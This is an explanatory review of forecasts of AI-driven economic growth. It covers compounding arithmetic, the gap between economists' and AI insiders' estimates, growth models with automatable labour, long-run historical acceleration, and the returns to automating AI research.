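# AI-driven economic growth and AGI timelines: the arguments for fast growth and the record of the forecasts

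## What counts as fast growth, and why does the date of AGI matter to it?

Real output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. Some AI researchers, company heads and economists expect artificial intelligence to raise growth to 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year, starting within a decade or so, once machines can do most of the work people now do. Most economists who have estimated the effect expect AI to add less than two percentage points to annual growth, and several expect a small fraction of one point. The disagreement is partly about economics and partly about when AI will become that capable, and a forecaster's assumption about the date can matter as much as anything in the economic model.

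### Output, inputs and the 2 percent record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists remove the effect of changing prices to get real GDP, and divide by the population to get GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and GDP per person by 2 percent, total GDP grows by about 3 percent. Some forecasters of AI's effects use US GDP per person, while others use total US GDP or world output, so their figures are not always comparable.

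An economy produces output using capital (such as machines, buildings and software) and labour (the hours people work). Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of capital and labour. TFP growth is the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour cannot explain, and it comes mainly from better technology.

In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones plotted US GDP per person over 150 years and found that a line rising by 2 percent a year fits it very well, although single decades ran faster or slower. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s, he attributed 1.3 to total factor productivity (TFP), 0.5 to rising education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. More than half of the TFP contribution, 0.7 points, came from devoting a growing share of the economy to research, and that share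 cannot keep growing forever.

A forecast that AI will add one point to growth is different from a forecast that growth will be 3 percent, because other sources of growth may fade. TFP growth in private business slowed from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards, and Jones expects several of the older sources of growth to weaken. Electricity, the combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived without lifting growth above its 2 percent trend, and he suggests that a new technology of that kind every few decades may be what kept growth from falling below it. AI could therefore contribute a good deal while growth stays at 2 percent.

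### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a larger base. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so an economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. This shortcut is less accurate at high rates (at 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is 2.6), so the table below uses exact values.

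| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend starting from the last column, by first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and a country that kept up that pace for 30 years would be a hundred times as rich. They bet that most people who start this way would choose much lower growth rates than people who guess the rate directly.

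AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that ten years of 20 percent annual growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's pace. East Asian economies grew by around 12 percent a year at their peak, but they were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

The later fast growth starts, the faster it must also be to reach a given level of output by a given date. Suppose output is to double in 15 years but grows only 2 percent a year for the first ten. It must then grow more than 10 percent a year for the last five.

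Economists also distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. A technology with a level effect makes the economy permanently larger, but growth then returns to its old rate. In Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate, for example, AI raises productivity by 15 percent over about ten years, or roughly 1.5 points a year while the gain lasts. A growth effect persists because the technology keeps speeding up further improvement. Totals are easily confused with annual rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a "25-fold" difference between an estimate of 0.71 percent by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and one of 18 percent by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is annual, so the difference in annual rates is about 250-fold.

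### Thresholds, and what AGI means

No single number marks the start of "fast" growth. The strictest term in common use is "explosive growth", which means about ten times today's rate of roughly 3 percent a year, so the usual threshold is 30 percent. Tom Davidson used it in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used it later, according to FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. Moll and Imas collect three figures from people in the AI industry: 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic; 30 percent and beyond from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner; and yearly doubling, or 100 percent, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Growth of 12 percent would fall within Amodei's range but far below the other two figures.

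Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. World output once took centuries to double and now takes 20 to 25 years. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explained that an acceleration of similar size would mean a doubling every five years or less. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15 percent a year, half the threshold for explosive growth.

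Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The term describes ability and doesn't imply any particular rate of economic growth. Definitions vary in ways that matter for growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that outperforms the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs that are not very physical. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from a stronger condition, in which AI does every cognitive task and AI with advanced robots does every physical one. A forecast of AGI in the white-collar sense by 2030 therefore doesn't imply a date for machines that can do physical work such as building a house.

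An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated milestone near it, will arrive. Careful forecasters give a probability for each year instead of a single date. The choice of milestone matters. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, compare their dates for several milestones and differ by factors of two or three. One of the milestones is sustained GDP growth above 5 percent. A date for that milestone is already a growth forecast, so using it as evidence for fast growth would be circular.

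AGI matters to explosive growth because it could supply the labour. According to Karger and colleagues, 62 percent of American adults are in the labour force. If all the others joined it, the workforce would grow by about three fifths, and could do so only once. Thirty percent growth for 15 years multiplies output by 51, so with an unchanged population each member of that enlarged workforce would have to produce about 32 times as much as a worker does today. At the historical pace of 2 percent a year, productivity would rise by only about a third. No human workforce could make up the difference, and those who predict explosive growth expect AI systems to become the workforce. In the fast case in Jones's slides for a 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, billions of virtual research assistants, each running 100 times faster than a person, invent better chips, robots and medicines.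 Without that kind of labour, the prediction of explosive growth has no basis, and a delay in developing it would delay the growth.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compiles the published estimates and reports that most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth from 2025 to 2035, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30. His draft table covers 14 studies. Ten of them estimate 1.5 points or less, including Acemoglu (0.07), the Penn Wharton Budget Model (0.15), the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe (0.2) and Goldman Sachs (1.5). Two more fall between 2 and 3 points, and the last two are Korinek and Donghyun Suh at 18 and the research institute Epoch AI at 30.

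The entries are not strictly comparable. Acemoglu's is for TFP, Goldman's for output per worker and Epoch's for world output. Converting from one measure to another might change a figure by half, which is small compared with the gap of two orders of magnitude between entries. A more serious problem is that the two highest entries depend on stated assumptions. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if machines took over all work within 20 years. Epoch's 30 percent comes from its model's default settings, and Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years.

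The low estimates also rest on assumptions about ability. Acemoglu took a 2023 estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy and multiplied it by another that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which gave 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs at 27 percent per task and, since labour accounts for only part of a task's cost, arrived at a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over the decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

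A good part of the gap between 0.07 and 18 therefore comes from different assumptions about what AI can do, before any economic modeling. Acemoglu's formula uses a fixed share of exposed tasks, estimated when GPT-4 was new, while Korinek and Suh let the share rise to 100 percent by a chosen year. Neither calculation is wrong given its assumptions.

### Capability, adoption, output

Every forecast of AI-driven growth depends on judgements about when AI will be able to do a given range of work, how soon and how widely firms will use it for that work, and how much total output will then rise. Forecasters often leave one or two of these judgements unstated.

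*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models US GDP under different explicit assumptions about AI. The inputs are the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, the gain per task, and the split between replacing workers and assisting them. Only these inputs differ between scenarios. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and in the substantial scenario it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so it is a poor guide to the years after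 2030.

The date of AGI enters at the capability stage, and compounding magnifies its effect. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year until AGI arrives and at 30 percent afterward. If AGI arrives in five years, output in year 15 is 15 times today's. If it arrives in ten, output is 4.5 times today's. Real disputes about growth also turn on timing. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones does.

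Two people can agree on the date of AGI and still disagree about how quickly it will be adopted. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* recounts that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920. A forecaster who expects AI to spread like electricity will put the growth decades after the invention, while one who expects AI to do much of the work of installing itself will predict a shorter delay.

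They can also agree on both and disagree about output. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent, and they have bet money against 15 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much of the dispute over growth comes from the date of AGI. Cunningham thinks people differ about growth mainly because they differ about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this in a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above official projections of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The researchers then asked people to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most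 cognitive and physical tasks. Economists still expected growth of only about 3.5 percent. The variation in experts' long-run forecasts came mostly from their beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from their beliefs about how soon it would exist.

The result is evidence that growth forecasts depend on more than AGI timelines. How much the timeline matters depends on how much growth a person expects from AGI. Someone who expects 3.5 percent will barely revise the forecast if the date moves by ten years, while someone who expects 30 percent has a forecast for the 2030s that depends almost entirely on the date.

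Current data do little to settle whether AI will bring fast growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI use was growing rapidly in mid-2026, but most firms used it lightly or not at all, and its effect on economy-wide productivity growth appeared small. Korinek and colleagues point out that such small effects are consistent with a future in which AI changes little, but also with the first years of one in which it changes almost everything. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the economy of 2026 would look much the same in either case.

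## Why would machines that can do all human work make growth explode?

The case for explosive growth rests on economic theory and the very long historical record, because the economy of 2026 would look much the same whether or not an explosion was coming. The theory is standard growth economics with one change, the assumption that machines can do the work of people.

### Capital without more workers

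A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of technology, capital and labour. A common version is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology (total factor productivity), K is capital and L is labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use these exponents, which roughly match the shares of income that go to capital owners and workers.

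Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A second copy of every factory, with its own workforce, produces as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, and an economy with a fixed workforce needs ten times the capital to produce twice as much. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another.

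Investment therefore cannot sustain growth by itself. Each new machine adds less output than the last, while the amount of equipment wearing out grows in proportion to the total stock, until all investment goes on replacements. More workers would relieve the labour shortage, but a country cannot produce workers by investing its output. Economists call capital accumulable because investment can increase it, and human labour is not accumulable in this sense. Output per person in rich economies keeps growing because technology improves.

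### Labour that firms can build

Now suppose that firms can build machines that do everything a worker does. They can then increase the supply of labour by investing, as they already do with capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models economists have made of this case. In the simplest one, machines substitute perfectly for people, and output is

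Y = A × K + B × L

where A is now what one unit of capital produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. As machines multiply, the human contribution becomes negligible and output rises in proportion to capital. Each new machine adds as much as the last, because it no longer needs a person to run it.

In many models, growth can explode even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, only has to rise above 1. Trammell and Korinek put it at no higher than 1 today.

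The speed of growth then follows from a short formula:

growth of capital = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output, its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year (depreciation). Investment adds 7.1 percent to the capital stock and depreciation removes 5 percent, so growth is about 2 percent. If cheap AI labour lets the country produce the same output with capital worth one year of output, investment adds 25 percent and growth is 20 percent. The table shows growth under different assumptions.

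| Case | Saving rate | Capital ÷ annual output | Depreciation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workforce | 25% | 3.5 | 5% | 2.1% |
| Full automation, cheap | 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| Full automation, expensive | 25% | 3.5 | 5% | 2.1% |
| Cheap, with more saving | 35% | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Cheap, but machines wear out quickly | 25% | 1 | 20% | 5% |

The formula also holds for today's economy, but there the ratio of capital to output rises when people save more. If a country with a human workforce doubled its saving rate to 50 percent, its capital would at first grow by about 9 percent a year. But because capital would outgrow the workforce, its growth would fall back to 2 percent by the time it was worth seven years of output. In a fully automated economy the ratio would not rise, so the faster growth would last.

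The third row shows why full automation must also be cheap for growth to explode. If machines do everything but take 3.5 years' worth of output to build, the economy grows no faster than one with human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that for growth to exceed 30 percent even if technology stood still, an AI that does the work of one person would have to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, that is about $15,000.

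Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. It combines chip prices of the time with a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the figure is instead 10^16, which researchers also consider plausible, the AI worker would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would be unlikely at those prices. But the chip price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years.

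The estimate leaves out robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that so much new demand would cause. It also treats depreciation as negligible, although the cost of computing is based on chips that last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with depreciation of about 30 percent a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries have not.

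High robot costs may only delay explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek consider robots that can do all work but never get cheaper to build. As long as technology keeps raising wages, the robots eventually cost less than the workers they replace, and their cost advantage keeps growing.

### Ideas and a rising growth rate

In the examples so far, growth is fast but steady because technology does not improve. Growth accelerates once technology also improves as output grows. All producers can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine or a worker. In Davidson's example, one factory's use of a new solar panel design does not stop another factory from using it. An economy that doubles its capital and labour doubles its output without any new ideas. If it also spends some of that output on research, technology improves and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing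 returns to scale. Each round of investment yields proportionally more than the one before, so the growth rate rises.

But ideas also get harder to find, which slows growth. Returns to research measure how many times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of 0.32 for the US economy, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by about 25 percent. In their model, growth accelerates if this figure and the exponent on inputs that can be accumulated add up to more than 1. With human labour, capital is the only such input and its exponent is about 0.3, so the sum is about 0.62. If AI can replace workers, the exponent rises to about 1 and the sum to about 1.32.

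FAI objects that models of this type sit on a knife edge. If returns to capital are slightly less than constant, growth fades, and if they are slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. That is true when technology stands still, but if it improves with returns to research of 0.32, the exponent on capital could be as low as 0.68 before acceleration stopped, which is a wide margin. Davidson makes the same objection to models that produce steady growth forever, because they usually need a parameter to take one exact value and there is seldom a reason why it should.

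FAI's second objection is harder to answer. The figure of 0.32 comes from an economy of human researchers, and FAI predicts that it will drift toward zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. At zero, cheap AI labour would still produce steady growth of 20 percent, as in the saving example, but growth would no longer accelerate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) provides some support for this objection. It finds that productivity, across countries and periods, has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its growth rate tends to fall. But all those economies depended on human labour, so the finding is a weak guide to one that does not.

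The supply of land and raw materials would stay fixed. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent, so everything that investment can increase has an exponent of about 0.95. If technology improved by a constant 1 percent a year, output growth would settle at 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when people do the work. A resource that nothing else could replace would eventually slow growth, but in their models this happens only after a substantial period of acceleration.

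Across the models Trammell and Korinek review, automating production sharply raises growth, and in nearly all of them workers' share of income falls toward zero, though wages could rise or fall. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, and they find no sign of the change in data up to 2025, in which capital and labour still complement each other and growth is not rising.

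### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The historical argument is that the same feedback operated for most of human history, with people in the place of AI. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this feedback with two assumptions. Each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a larger population produces more inventions. Technology limits how many people the land can feed, so better technology leads to a larger population. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes growth faster than exponential.

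The record fits fairly well. World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Kremer found that, over the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. By 1500 they ranked in the same order by technology as they had by population in 10,000 BC, although Davidson notes that Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

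Total output accelerated too. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) divided two million years of world output into periods of hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the period before. Hanson wrote that this pattern "weakly suggests" another such change within a century, after which output might double in days.

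In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman fitted a single curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. In his preferred estimate, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Each doubling then takes about two thirds as long as the last, so the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, with a median date of 2047. Davidson reports that the same model puts the first year of growth above 30 percent at 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

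Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it seem, and he accepts that it could collapse as well as accelerate. The model contains nothing about AI, so 2047 is not a forecast of when AI will arrive. In 1960, similar reasoning about population produced a mock doomsday date in November 2026.

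Growth at the technological frontier stopped accelerating long ago. Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow rich. From about 1880, higher output in developed countries led to richer people instead of more people, so it no longer led to more inventors. Kremer's fuller model also predicts such a slowdown. Roodman's curve includes no slowdown, and growth since 1960 has been slower than it implies.

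AI systems that can replace workers would restore the link, because more ideas would lead to more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson therefore thinks the old models deserve trust again only if such systems arrive. If growth instead stopped accelerating because research became harder, additional AI researchers might not restart the acceleration. But Davidson concluded that falling birth rates would have ended it even if research had been much easier. Without advanced AI, he expects growth to slow, because a population that grows more slowly supplies fewer new researchers.

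### How good are the ancient figures?

The oldest figures are partly guesses. Roodman weights his data with published error margins of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumes an income of $400 a year per person, roughly subsistence. Before 1500, he has world income estimates for only two dates, the years 1 and 1000, and fills the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling during the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

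Agreement between datasets adds little reassurance because the datasets are not independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run: a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), which Hanson started from, and one that continues the work of Angus Maddison, which Roodman started from. Both rely heavily on the population figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978.

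Kremer has a partial defence. McEvedy and Jones thought population rose after a great invention and then levelled off, so they had no reason to build a smooth acceleration into their numbers. Random errors would also tend to hide the pattern he found, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast.

The same record also fits a history in which growth stayed close to zero and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a change of that kind, according to Davidson, and even Roodman's model underpredicts how fast growth rose at the time. A single jump would weaken the claim that scale alone speeds up growth, but not the argument from cheap AI labour, which needs only investment and machines that can do the work.

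### Benjamin Jones's review

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and found 30 percent growth very unlikely. He accepts that growth accelerated greatly in the past. If incomes had always grown as fast as they have since 1870, people a few centuries earlier would have been too poor to survive. But he rejects the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has already done so, from 0.3 to 3 percent, since that ratio depends on the starting point. Growth of 0.03 percent in ancient times would make the increase a hundredfold, and zero growth would make it infinite. Jones argues that history supports an increase of about three percentage points, not one close to 30.

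Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. He agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. His reply shows that an unprecedented rate is not impossible, but a reason to expect one has to come from the economics of AI labour.

Jones also questions whether more machines would produce what people want. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but adding a thousand more would not get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs a new invention, then new infrastructure, and the owners and workers who depend on the old system will resist both. This objection challenges the production argument, which assumes that ten times the machinery produces ten times the output. Jones adds that tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest.

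Davidson answered by pointing to what rich people already buy. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people spend more than $1 million. If AI could bring everyone up to that level in 18 years, output would grow 30 percent a year without anyone having to invent new goods. Jones responded that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills also explains part of the gap, and that AI could supply skills directly.

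Jones and Davidson came closest to agreeing on how long such growth could last. At 30 percent annual growth, income would grow about 700-fold in 25 years and 250-billion-fold in a century. US income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Jones found a burst of perhaps a decade more plausible, and Davidson agreed that the longer such growth lasts, the less plausible it becomes.

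### How confident are the proponents?

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth once AI can substitute broadly for workers. Increasing returns would make growth accelerate. The number of AI workers could grow very quickly even without new technology. And widespread automation could cause a one-time rise in output so large that growth would exceed 30 percent a year for some years.

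They weigh these against nine objections. They think each of five has a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that does not reliably do what its users intend, and statistics that miss the growth. They give each of the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance: unexpectedly difficult research, a preference for human-made goods and services, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and physical limits.

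They expect regulation of AI to be about as imperfect as the control of nuclear weapons, because the economic and military rewards are so large. Britain once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smuggling continued and it had dropped the bans by the 1840s. One country that allowed full automation might be enough for growth to explode, although the first advanced systems will need large computing centres that regulators can find.

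Shortages of land and energy would limit growth later. Buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that resources would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold even without gains in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so these limits could cut an explosion short without preventing it.

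Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth. If full automation eventually multiplied output by 10,000, and the gain were spread evenly over 80 years, growth would be only 12 percent a year. Average growth falls below 30 percent if the process takes more than 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition is about 30 to 40 years, so the average could be above or below 30 percent. They expect growth to be concentrated near the end, when the last obstacles to full automation disappear.

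Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth by the century's end is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonable. Their individual ratings would give a lower figure if the objections were independent. With a 20 percent chance for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four, the chance that none applies is about 27 percent. They go higher because they think the objections are linked, since very capable AI that is good at getting around one obstacle will probably be good at getting around others. This is reasonable, but their estimate then depends heavily on what intelligence can achieve, and they have little direct evidence about that.

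Davidson's estimate in 2021 was more cautious. He gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of more than 10 percent. He based this on a chance above 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a chance above one third that it would then cause such growth. Someone who keeps his second figure but is now almost certain that such AI will arrive this century should put the overall probability above one third. Neither estimate gives a probability for the next decade, and explosive growth within that decade would also require AI labour that is cheap from the start.

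## Could automating AI research bring fast growth sooner?

Machines that can do nearly all work cheaply could make growth explode, but they may be a long way off, especially for physical work. Some forecasters expect them sooner, arguing that if AI first automates the research that improves AI, it could then quickly solve the remaining problems in automating everything else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that automating AI research would be "enough to kick off intense feedback loops" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, 2025). He accepted that robots might take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but he argued that the automated researchers would then remove the remaining obstacles. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than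 people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. The research happens mostly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have more data on this work than on any other. A company can also use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, while a better chip usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

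Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### An equation for ideas

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas, and many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it:

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 41 percent. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

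growth of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. AI researchers are different because better software increases their number. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual way to model this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A, where C is the stock of chips. The growth rate becomes

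growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Returns to research, r, are λ ÷ β. Progress accelerates as software improves if r is above 1, even without more chips, and slows if r is below 1. This process is called the software feedback loop.

If r = 1.2 and no effort is duplicated, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double the efficiency of software. The second doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the first. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the second doubling takes 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

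| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Total time if the first doubling takes a year | Software gain before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | no end, progress slows | never |
| 1 | 1 | no end, progress is steady | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 years | 100-fold |

The totals are finite because the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a limited time. Real software would reach some limit first, so the last column matters. If r is only a little above 1, software has to improve enormously before progress becomes much faster, and it may reach its limit before then.

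The totals also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes two months instead of a year, the runaway at r = 1.2 lasts a year and a half. Duplicated effort makes the totals longer. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 2, the total rises from 3.4 years to 6.3.

### How hard are ideas to find?

The main evidence that research has diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in agriculture and medicine. If AI researchers faced the returns of 0.32 that these data imply for the US economy, the software feedback loop would soon fade, because each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

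But diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. In chips, the research workforce grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. Returns to research were therefore about 5, meaning five doublings of density for each doubling of the workforce. Ideas became much harder to find, yet progress would have accelerated if the workforce had grown in step with chip performance. Whether AI research could produce an explosion depends on how steeply returns diminish in AI software.

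*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates from several fields, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli calculates it by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency (recently about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold).

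Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns (r) between 1.2 and 1.9, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it down. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple example above, the first doubling would have to take about two months at r = 1.2, or five to six months at r = 1.9, to reach that speed so soon, so their result depends on a fast start as well as high returns.

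The rate of efficiency growth is the least reliable number in these estimates. Tadepalli's sources for it range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without specific innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on how much computing power is used. If that is right, much past software progress would not have happened with a fixed stock of chips, and the returns that matter for a software explosion are well below 1.

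### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could produce far more ideas than they could test.

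If research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the workforce on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 41 percent. This halves the returns to labour, so returns of 1.5 would become 0.75, too low to sustain the explosion. If experiments are harder to replace than this, even an unlimited workforce could raise research output only up to a ceiling.

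This problem can be hard to see in the historical estimates, because computing power grew rapidly while the workforce was also growing. An estimate that attributes all the progress to researchers will be too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows.

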